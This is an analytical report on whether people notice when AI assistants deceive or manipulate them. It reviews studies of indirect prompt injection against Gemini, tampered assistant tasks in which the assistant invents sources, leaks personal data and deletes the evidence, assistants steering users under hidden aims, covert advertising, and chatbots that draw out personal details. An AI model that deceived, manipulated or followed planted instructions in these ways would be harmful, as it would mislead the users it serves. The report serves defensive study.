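People see many more routine notifications than security warnings. If they learn to dismiss one kind without looking, they might dismiss the other too.

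There is reasonable evidence that people who get used to ignoring one warning also ignore others that look like it. The Internet Explorer users who ignored the phishing warning often confused it with less serious ones. Egelman and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Windows dialog boxes, in which people who had learned to dismiss one warning dismissed a similar one in a different situation and paid attention again only when they saw a more alarming one.

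There is weaker evidence that notifications unrelated to security make people ignore security warnings. In the PDF study, 56% of those who ignored the warning blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general, but people's explanations of their own inattention aren't very reliable. In the app-store experiment, phone notifications had not stopped the students from noticing permission warnings. Android users received nearly 26 notifications a day on average, according to a study that Vance and colleagues cite, yet the students began by refusing 87% of risky apps. However, they had just learned from the quiz what to look for.

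A direct test would randomly give some people many more routine notifications for a few weeks, then show everyone the same security warning. Varying how closely the notifications resembled the warning would show whether a distinctive design is enough to keep people noticing it.

### Permission requests from an assistant

An assistant that acts for its user can ask permission before it sends an email, opens a link or shares a file. These requests resemble the app-store warnings because most of the actions are harmless and the user wants to get on with the task.

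The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of their attention. Suppose Joan's assistant makes 100 requests, two of which she should refuse. If she reads every request and decides correctly, she approves 98%. If she approves everything without looking, the rate rises only to 100%, although she misses both bad requests.

Researchers need to know which requests a careful user would refuse and count those separately, as the app-store experiment did. Students whose warnings always looked the same were accepting 45% of risky apps after three weeks, even though they had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse.

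## Do people notice when their own assistant deceives them?

A permission request at least gives the user a decision to make, but an assistant does much of its work without asking permission. If Joan Pettifer asks hers to summarise the morning's email and an outsider has tampered with the summary, she receives it without any request she could refuse.

### From inspecting to delegating

People who open an unexpected email have a reason to wonder who sent it and why, but people who give an assistant a task have already decided to rely on it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that people ask whether an email is safe when they inspect it, but whether a task is done when they delegate it.

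Suppose an attacker who has compromised Joan's assistant wants her to register for the fake workshop. An email would have to get her attention, explain who was writing and give her a reason to act. The assistant could instead include the suggestion in an answer she asked for, when she is ready to act on it. If she then asked the assistant whether the workshop was genuine, its answer would look like a second opinion but come from the same compromised system.

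The attacker may not need Joan to click. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. If Joan used such an assistant, she might not have a chance to notice the deception until the assistant had acted.

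### Following a wrong answer

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and describes how users overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its advice when it is wrong. Both errors are familiar from older systems in fields such as aviation.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 359 people seven puzzles for which a wrong answer comes to mind more easily than the right one. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer to the others.

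| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answer was always the tempting one and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway. The 14.3-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If people who didn't consult it did as well as those who worked alone, wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of consultations (14.3 ÷ 52.8 ≈ 27%).

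People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone.

Experience might teach people to be more careful. To test this, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, some participants had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. The fifth discussion showed how persuasive it still was:

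| After each discussion | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an assistant that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. Jones and colleagues treat 38% and 48% as not really different. But participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the advice by, and they couldn't look anything up. The questions were so hard that students in an earlier test got only 47% of them right, although each had just two possible answers.

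Feedback helped much less in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people learned after each puzzle whether they had been right and earned money for correct answers. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The difference may be that the chatbot was wrong at random, so people could learn from feedback that it was unreliable but not which answers to reject.

A compromised assistant could be harder to catch than either, because an attacker would probably want it to work normally until the one answer that mattered. By then, its good record would make people more likely to trust it. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues included a small version of this case. Twenty-four people had an assistant that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. It persuaded them clearly more often than chance would explain.

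### How a message can turn an assistant against its user

An assistant that reads email should take instructions from its user and treat strangers' messages only as material to work on. But a language model can treat a sentence in a stranger's message as an instruction and carry it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to demonstrate attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They put instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. When the account's owner later asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the planted text and followed it. Some of the 14 attacks, including phishing and false information, work by misleading the user. Others acted directly, by deleting calendar events, sending out private emails or opening a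 window in a connected home.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale they adapted from the car industry. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then began asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and using software to look for planted instructions. The researchers estimate that such defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium, so the 73% figure doesn't describe assistants in late 2026.

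Since the researchers attacked only themselves, the demonstration can't show whether an unsuspecting user would notice. Google's confirmation requests depend on users noticing. So does protection against an assistant with a hidden aim, because there may be no planted text for software to find.

### Nine tampered tasks

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether people notice when their own assistant deceives them. They recruited 303 people through Prolific and gave each three tasks to complete with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Half of the participants used language models every day, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs.

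The researchers had tampered with all nine tasks:

| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert changed the spelling of a word |
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV inflated one candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a questionnaire raised the patient's depression score |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code skewed the assessment |
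| Answer a question with sources | A web page stopped the assistant from searching, and it invented its sources |
| Recommend a software package | A planted document led it to recommend a malicious one |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | It copied medical details into the flight booking |
| Reply to email | It sent personal data to an outsider and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | A tampered tool added $10 to a competitor's fare |

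Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer shown once at the start, a reminder with an icon that accompanied every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious and stayed until acknowledged. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire on whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output. Anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as noticing and then had to describe what seemed wrong.

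| Warning | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert on suspicious output | 25.0% |

Far fewer people correctly described the attack. The rate was 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert, although one passage in the paper calls these figures perception rates. Some people may have described it correctly because the alert pointed to the problem.

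Only 24% of those who got the disclaimer confirmed that they had noticed it, so the 8.6% is probably close to the rate with no warning. The reminder and the alert both did better than the disclaimer, by more than chance would readily explain. The five-point gap between those two could easily be chance.

### Tasks or people?

The abstract of *Are You Sure?* says that 8.6% of participants noticed the attacks, but the figure seems to be a share of tasks. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes. Its methods section has 101, 103 and 99 people in the disclaimer, reminder and alert groups, while its results have 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit only the second set, with three tasks per person:

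- Disclaimer: 47 of 549 tasks (8.6%)
- Reminder: 36 of 180 tasks (20.0%)
- Alert: 45 of 180 tasks (25.0%)

Together these make 128 of 909 tasks (14.1%), which matches the paper's overall rate. The rate is higher when counted by person, as 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

The uneven group sizes are another reason for caution about the comparison between warnings. If everyone had an equal chance of getting each warning, random assignment would be very unlikely to produce groups as uneven as 183, 60 and 60. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they added people to the disclaimer group later, for example, those people might have differed from the rest.

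It is also unclear when participants were questioned. In the procedure as described, they finished all three tasks before being asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, but the sample questionnaire covers only one task. Two questions after that one, the questionnaire reveals that hidden content had manipulated the output. If participants filled it in after each task, they would have known to look for tampering from the second task on, and the results would overstate how often unsuspecting users notice it. If they answered only at the end, some may have forgotten something odd from the first task.

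### What the noticing rates leave out

Every task contained an attack, so the experiment didn't measure how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong. Some of the 47 reports in the disclaimer group may have been about an awkward phrase or a slow reply. Counting "unsure" answers as noticing makes such false alarms more likely.

The alert may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling tampered tasks from untampered ones. Suppose the false-alarm rate, the share of untampered tasks in which participants would have reported something odd, was 4% with the disclaimer and 14% with the alert. Sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.4 in both groups. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 4% with the alert, d′ would have risen to about 1.1. The published results are consistent with either false-alarm rate for the alert group.

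The alert also depends on the attack being detected first. The researchers knew where the attacks were, but a real product would need software to find them, and that software would miss some. If it caught half, and people noticed the rest at the disclaimer group's rate, the overall noticing rate would be about 17% (0.5 × 25.0 + 0.5 × 8.6). The rate could be lower if users assumed that no alert meant no attack. The software would also show alerts during harmless work, and people pay less attention to alerts they see often.

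Participants in the alert group reported nothing odd in three-quarters of tasks, even though the alert was designed to appear when the output was suspicious. Some may have taken the alert for a routine notice, and others may have looked at the output and found nothing wrong.

The size of the threat is also hard to judge from these attacks. They were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to what a particular user tends to check, which would make the attack harder to notice. But some of the attacks did little damage. A user might reasonably ignore a misspelled word in a cover letter, which is far less serious than sending private data to a criminal. The candidates, patients and inboxes were also invented, so participants had nothing of their own at stake and may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

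The participants had used the assistant for less than an hour, so it wasn't really their own. Someone who has relied on an assistant for months may trust it more, but may also recognise when it behaves strangely.

### Were technical experts easier to deceive?

Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced technical skills notice less than others because they judge the quality of the work and take the process behind it on trust. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

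| Warning | Technical experts noticed | Others noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Reminder | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Alert | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The experts did slightly worse in all three groups. Overall, they noticed something in 12.3% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for the others. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, which could well be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about seven points worse to two points better, and would be wider if it accounted for each person answering three times.

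No expert noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of other users did. Those percentages would fit 0 of 22 experts and 3 of 37 others, so the difference may come from just three people. The experts may also have had a different mix of tasks. According to the main text, the researchers assigned tasks at random, but according to one appendix, they gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds.

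The evidence that education doesn't help is somewhat better. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.0028). The test appears to treat each person's three answers as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. The evidence supports the conclusion that technical skill and education gave no visible protection, but not that experts are easier to deceive.

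It is also unclear whether distrustful people notice more attacks. Those who noticed an attack had trusted AI slightly less before the experiment, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for those who never did. But in another analysis in the same paper, initial trust made no difference to whether people noticed. Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to noticing. People with the least trust in the output noticed something odd in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for everyone else. But they rated their trust and reported anything odd in the same questionnaire, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice.

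### Errors that are hard to check

The alert helped far more with some tasks than with others:

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Reading a letter or looking up a source is quick, while comparing fares or checking whether an email is genuine takes more work. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the table compares counts of eight and ten people with two counts of three. The researchers also seem to have chosen these examples after seeing the results.

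The tasks also differed in how much evidence of the deception people could find, which may matter more. The letter contained a strange spelling, and anyone who looked up the invented sources would have found that they didn't exist. But the inflated fare looked like any other fare, and the email assistant had deleted the message it sent. An alert can make people look again, but in those two cases there was little to find. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that passing a decision to a human overseer doesn't help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

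Joan could easily catch a summary that misquoted her own project. But to notice that a summary had left out a colleague's warning about the fake workshop, she would have to read the original emails, which is the work she asked for a summary to avoid.

Partial checking carries a similar risk. One participant said they checked only the first few results and trusted the assistant once those matched. This is a sensible way to catch a careless assistant, whose mistakes could appear anywhere, but it works badly against an attack that affects one item near the end.

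Li and colleagues also report that people don't act on risks they recognise. Participants rated tampering with the medical report as the most severe of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, participants rate severity just after reading a description of the manipulation. The ratings therefore measure how severe people consider the attack once they know about it, not whether they saw the danger while writing the report.

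### More trust after a missed attack

Many participants who missed the attacks said afterwards that they trusted AI more than before, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. Some took the warnings as evidence of a well-made system. One IT professional said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

It was reasonable for these people to trust the assistant more, given what they had seen. It had apparently done three jobs well, and nobody had shown them otherwise, much like the participants who got no feedback in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But the questionnaire may already have told them about the manipulation by then. If so, some either took the description as hypothetical or didn't think it mattered.

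The experiment can't show how much the warnings added to trust, because the comparison leaves out everyone who noticed something. More people noticed with the reminder and the alert, so those left in the comparison may have been the most trusting to begin with. Comparing the change in trust across everyone in each group would avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues also propose using simulated attacks as training. In the reminder and alert groups, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But these people probably needed the training least, and nobody tested whether they noticed more attacks later. The small benefit of embedded training in the hospital trial is a discouraging precedent.

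### Bad security advice from a chatbot

A much smaller experiment recorded both what people did with bad advice and what they thought of it. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with a security chatbot's help. The five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen locks. The chatbot's model gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

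Eight of the 15 people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The paper also says that people completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice, but eight people following it twice and four following it once would make 20.

Unlike the larger experiment, this one included untampered tasks, so it gives some idea of false alarms:

| Chatbot | Tasks on which people distrusted it |
|---|---|
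| Good advice | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Bad advice | 17 of 28 (61%) |

These people could often tell good advice from bad. Five of the eight apparent false alarms were about the screen lock, where even the good chatbot had suggested long delays, so some of that distrust was justified. But the bad advice always came last, so some of the difference could reflect growing impatience or familiarity with the chatbot.

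Participants' prior knowledge affected whether they distrusted bad advice. Five of six distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock or set a very long delay, because they could see the danger of leaving a work laptop unlocked. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. This bad advice sounds sensible, and the chatbot explained that one program might catch what another missed. Accurate directions also raised trust, as when one participant rated the chatbot higher after it correctly explained where to find a setting, even though its advice about that setting was bad.

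Distrust didn't always stop people from following the advice. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway because they had never configured a firewall. Participants had no internet access and nobody to ask, so the experiment may exaggerate how often this happens. A real employee could search the web or call the IT department.

None of the participants reported suspecting the switch. They treated bad advice as an ordinary chatbot mistake, and several still called the assistant helpful at the end. Someone who suspects an attack would stop using the assistant and tell the security team, but someone who sees only a mistake may reject that one answer and keep using it.

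### Why noticing rates can't be compared with click rates

The 8.6% who noticed something can't be compared directly with the 10.4% who clicked on tailored emails in Braunschweig, because noticing and clicking are different measures. The two figures therefore don't show that assistants deceive about nine people in ten while emails deceive one in ten.

People who don't click on an email may not have noticed anything wrong. Suppose 1,000 people receive a tailored lure, 500 open it and 104 click. Of the 896 who don't click, 500 never saw the message. The other 396 may have been suspicious, busy or not interested in workshops. If only 80 of them recognised the lure, 8% of all recipients would have noticed it, about the same rate as for the assistant. In the assistant experiment, by contrast, the task required everyone to work with the tampered output.

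A click is also something people do, whereas researchers measure noticing by asking them afterwards. People can notice a problem and still accept the result, as the laptop experiment showed, or miss the attack and come to no harm, for example because they chose a different job candidate for their own reasons. When an assistant sends private data by itself, the harm may happen before the user has anything to notice.

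A fair comparison would deliver the same deception by email and through an assistant. Researchers could email half of a group an invitation to register on a fake page, and have an assistant recommend the same page to the other half. Both halves would also receive genuine invitations. The researchers would count how many people in each half entered their details on the fake page and how many turned down a genuine invitation. To reflect ordinary use, participants would need to have worked with the assistant for some weeks beforehand.

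## How far can an assistant with a hidden aim steer its user?

Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed tampered output, which is only weak evidence of how far an assistant can change someone's mind. In other experiments, researchers give an assistant a hidden aim, with no outsider involved, and measure how its users' choices and beliefs change.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as any covert steering of a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. Suppose Joan Pettifer asks her assistant which water-level sensor to buy. If a manufacturer has paid for the recommendation and the assistant presents it as neutral advice, the assistant is manipulating her. If it recommends an unsuitable sensor because it has misread the specifications, it has made an error. If it tells her that it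 represents a manufacturer and argues for that firm's sensor, it is persuading her openly, and she can discount the advice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation by its method, which is to bypass a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The study contrasts this with rational persuasion, which offers evidence the person can examine. An assistant that hid its commission but gave Joan only true and relevant reasons would be manipulative on the first definition but perhaps not on this one.

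An assistant with a hidden aim steers every user the same way, whereas errors can lead users in any direction. Researchers can therefore detect the aim's effect by comparing groups, even if no single user could.

### A biased adviser

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or clothes online, and the emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario came with a prewritten request for advice and four options, one best and three harmful. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees.

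Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, while others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option. A third group's assistant had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as urgency, charm and guilt. The published percentages imply these counts:

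| Assistant | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% (34 of 120) | 31.7% | 12.8% (15 of 117) | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% (70 of 114) | 5.3% | 42.3% (47 of 111) | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% (68 of 114) | 4.4% | 41.5% (51 of 123) | 13.0% |

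The abstract gives different financial figures for the first two assistants (35.8% and 62.3%), but the paper's effect sizes match the ones in the table.

The hidden aim raised the share of people who moved to a harmful option by about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. These increases measure steering better than the totals of 61% and 42%, because some people moved to a harmful option even with the neutral assistant. Three of the four options were harmful, so people who changed their minds for any reason could easily end up choosing one. The figures also include people who switched from one harmful option to another.

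Only about 23 of the 154 people whose assistant had a hidden aim (15%) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the financial scenarios, the share was 13% when the assistant had only the hidden aim and 29% when it also had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were 8% and 10%. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. But at least three-quarters of every group called the assistant helpful.

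### Do explicit tactics add anything?

In that experiment, the list of tactics made no visible difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. But the groups were small, so the tactics could still have raised that rate by 11 or 12 percentage points. In the ratings, the tactics seemed to strengthen the assistant's influence on financial decisions and weaken it on emotional ones.

The assistant without the list still received each participant's personality scores, along with instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. So the experiment didn't test an assistant given only an aim, though it does show that an operator doesn't need to supply a list of persuasion techniques.

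Akbulut and colleagues compared similar versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a much larger study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One version of the model was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

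In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% from the other version, but the two had similar effects on people's views and actions. The extra manipulation did make people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards on investments, and to change sides on supplements.

Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People's beliefs changed less in conversations that included these appeals, though the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

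### Advertising inside the answer

A hidden aim can be as ordinary as selling something. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, choosing them to suit the topic and a profile of the user that it inferred from the conversation. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality, then had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw a small "Sponsored" link on answers that contained adverts.

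Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed the chatbot had picked them because they were popular and trustworthy. The label helped only some people, because about half of those shown it didn't notice it. Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no.

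When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. Labelling the adverts lowered the ratings, but they stayed above those for the advert-free version. Some people had mistaken the advertisers' links for sources, which may explain part of the advantage. The higher ratings probably don't mean the answers were better. On a standard set of tasks, a language model judge gave a smaller GPT-4o model lower scores in every category when its answers included adverts.

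Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so small differences in the ratings are uncertain. The experiment also didn't measure sales. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, but only seven in the whole study clicked any link.

### Drawing out personal information

An assistant can also steer a conversation to collect information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to draw out personal details (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 2025). Some of the chatbots designed to do this asked directly, some gave useful help first, and some offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences.

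More than 90% of people who used the information-gathering chatbots disclosed personal data, compared with 24% when a form invited people to share data in return for a more personalised chat. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the 90% includes people who gave false answers. The chatbots could also ask repeatedly, while people saw the form before they had received any help.

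The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most data, but people trusted them less and lied to them more. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false details, mostly by checking answers against the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 came from users of the direct or help-first chatbots, four from users of the sympathetic one and three from users of the ordinary one. One user of a direct chatbot felt "interrogated", while a user of the sympathetic version compared it to chatting with a friend.

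The sympathetic version collected less than the other two but far more than the ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. It would therefore suit a collector who wants accurate data without arousing suspicion. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed their health or income less often. None of this is as sensitive as a password, but hobbies and job titles are useful for tailoring a later lure.

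### Does knowing the user make steering easier?

An assistant that someone has used for months may have far more information about them than these chatbots gathered in one session. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much that information helps.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages a model tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, add that such tailoring can help in advertising, health and politics. If so, an assistant could gain influence by wording the same recommendation differently for an anxious user and a confident one.

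Other studies show little gain from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues report that *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which compared conversations with written messages, found only small effects. The amount of factual information in the replies mattered more. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also tested political messages, and those aimed at particular kinds of people had mixed success against generic ones, which were already persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently.

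Shen and colleagues varied the assistant's hidden aim (harmful, benign or none) and its use of personal information in conversations with 1,035 people. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

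The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose assistant had a harmful aim. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a 30% chance to about 46%. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but that average covers every group and counts movement in both directions, so it doesn't measure successful steering.

The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's change of belief from the conversation. Adding the person's background and personality scores barely helped. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the real changes was 0.46 without that information and 0.45 with it, while another model's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42. This is evidence against a large role for personal traits, but it is indirect, because the models may have used the information badly.

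The experiment by Sabour and colleagues can't show whether personal information helps an assistant steer its user, because even the neutral assistant had the participants' personality scores. The political trials also involved open argument, where a good fact can help persuade almost anyone. When Joan wants a sensor, an assistant that has information about her budget and field sites could choose a bad option that looks right for her. Some of the assistants in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had commercial aims, but their information about participants came only from a questionnaire, not from months of use.

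### Does exposing the tactics reduce their effect?

Smith and colleagues adapted Shen's harmful assistant and tested whether people could resist it if they saw what it was doing. All 488 participants sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a label to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of how it might influence them and the aim behind it.

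| Interface | Belief before (0–100) | Average shift towards the assistant's aim |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 37.5 | 15.3 points |
| DISARM | 35.5 | 3.3 points |

Disclosure therefore made people more aware and also reduced the shift itself by 12 points, or 78%. After allowing for differences between topics, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 8 to 16 points. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the assistant's intentions less (3.5 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale). They were less inclined to act on its advice too, though this effect was smaller.

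The 15.3 points may overstate the assistant's influence. Smith and colleagues offered people topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence had been low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The study had no neutral assistant for comparison, so the size of that rise is unknown. But it should have affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the 12-point gap.

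Some of the gap could come from participants not wanting to look gullible after a warning about manipulation. The experiment also had no group that received only the general warning, which might have worked almost as well as the detailed labels. And because every assistant was harmful, the results can't show whether people became better at spotting manipulation or would have resisted good advice just as firmly.

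People in the DISARM group went along with the assistant in about 40% of their messages, including those sent before the warning. They argued with its claims in 28% and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards its aim, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

DISARM's labels came from the assistant's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real operator with a hidden aim wouldn't share that plan. When the researchers labelled replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with either. Shen and colleagues also found that existing methods for flagging manipulative text barely predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The best score, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.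 Software could therefore flag crude tactics and miss the replies that did the most to change someone's mind.

### From a stated choice to money or a password

Most of these results are ratings on a screen. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants played someone with an assigned problem, chose among unbranded products and faced no consequences for a bad choice. If they had been spending their own money, they might have read reviews, asked a friend or put off the purchase. The 33-point increase in harmful financial choices therefore doesn't estimate how many more people would lose money in real life.

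Akbulut and colleagues came closer to real stakes by letting people commit bonus payments they believed were theirs. On investments, people who had talked to either version of the model were more likely to stake an extra bonus of about a dollar than those who had read the cards. On public policy, the model changed opinions and made people more willing to act in some ways, such as signing a petition, but had no clear effect on donations. On supplements, it changed some beliefs but had no clear effect on spending. The people who staked their bonus on investments were backing a plan they had chosen themselves, with a chance of doubling their money, which is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

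How well a stated choice predicts harm also depends on what the person already planned to do. If Joan has a budget for a sensor and intends to order one today, the assistant only has to change which one she buys. She will supply the payment details herself, and a modest change in preference could be enough to cost her money. The fake product in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues is such a case.

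To get a user's password or an unplanned bank transfer, the assistant would have to get her to do something she hadn't intended and may know to refuse. None of these experiments tested either request, so their results are better evidence about bad purchases and biased advice than about stolen accounts.

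## Which checks work when people cannot tell?

People who believe a lure can still avoid harm if the next step doesn't depend on what they believe. Suppose Joan Pettifer accepts the workshop invitation, and its registration page sends her to a copy of her university's sign-in page. Whether she comes to harm depends on how she signs in.

### A key that works only on the real website

If Joan logs in with a password, her only protection is noticing that the fake page has the wrong web address. A code sent to her phone by text message adds less protection than it seems to, because she can type that into the fake page too. Google's *New research* (2019) describes phishing pages that test the victim's password in real time and then ask for the code.

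A passkey leaves her with nothing to type. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, explain the procedure:

1. When Joan sets up the passkey, her phone or laptop creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key and sends the university the public key, which can check a signature but not make one.
2. When she signs in, the university's server sends a challenge, a fresh piece of random data.
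3. Her browser passes on the challenge together with the domain of the page she is on, and the device looks for a passkey made for that domain.
4. Joan unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and it signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key and lets her in.

The process stops at step 3 on the copied page because the browser uses the page's actual address. A page at "g00gle.com" can't get a signature for google.com, however genuine it looks. Joan never sees the private key, so she can't type it or read it out to a caller. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, works the same way.

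Google's year-long study, run with two American universities, measured how well different checks stopped account hijacking. It covered 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*.

| Extra check at sign-in | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
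| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |

Questions such as where the user last signed in stopped as little as 10% of phishing, because a fake page can ask them too. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but Google's announcement doesn't include how many of these users were attacked. If only 30 were, for example, zero victims would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. People who buy security keys may also be unusually careful.

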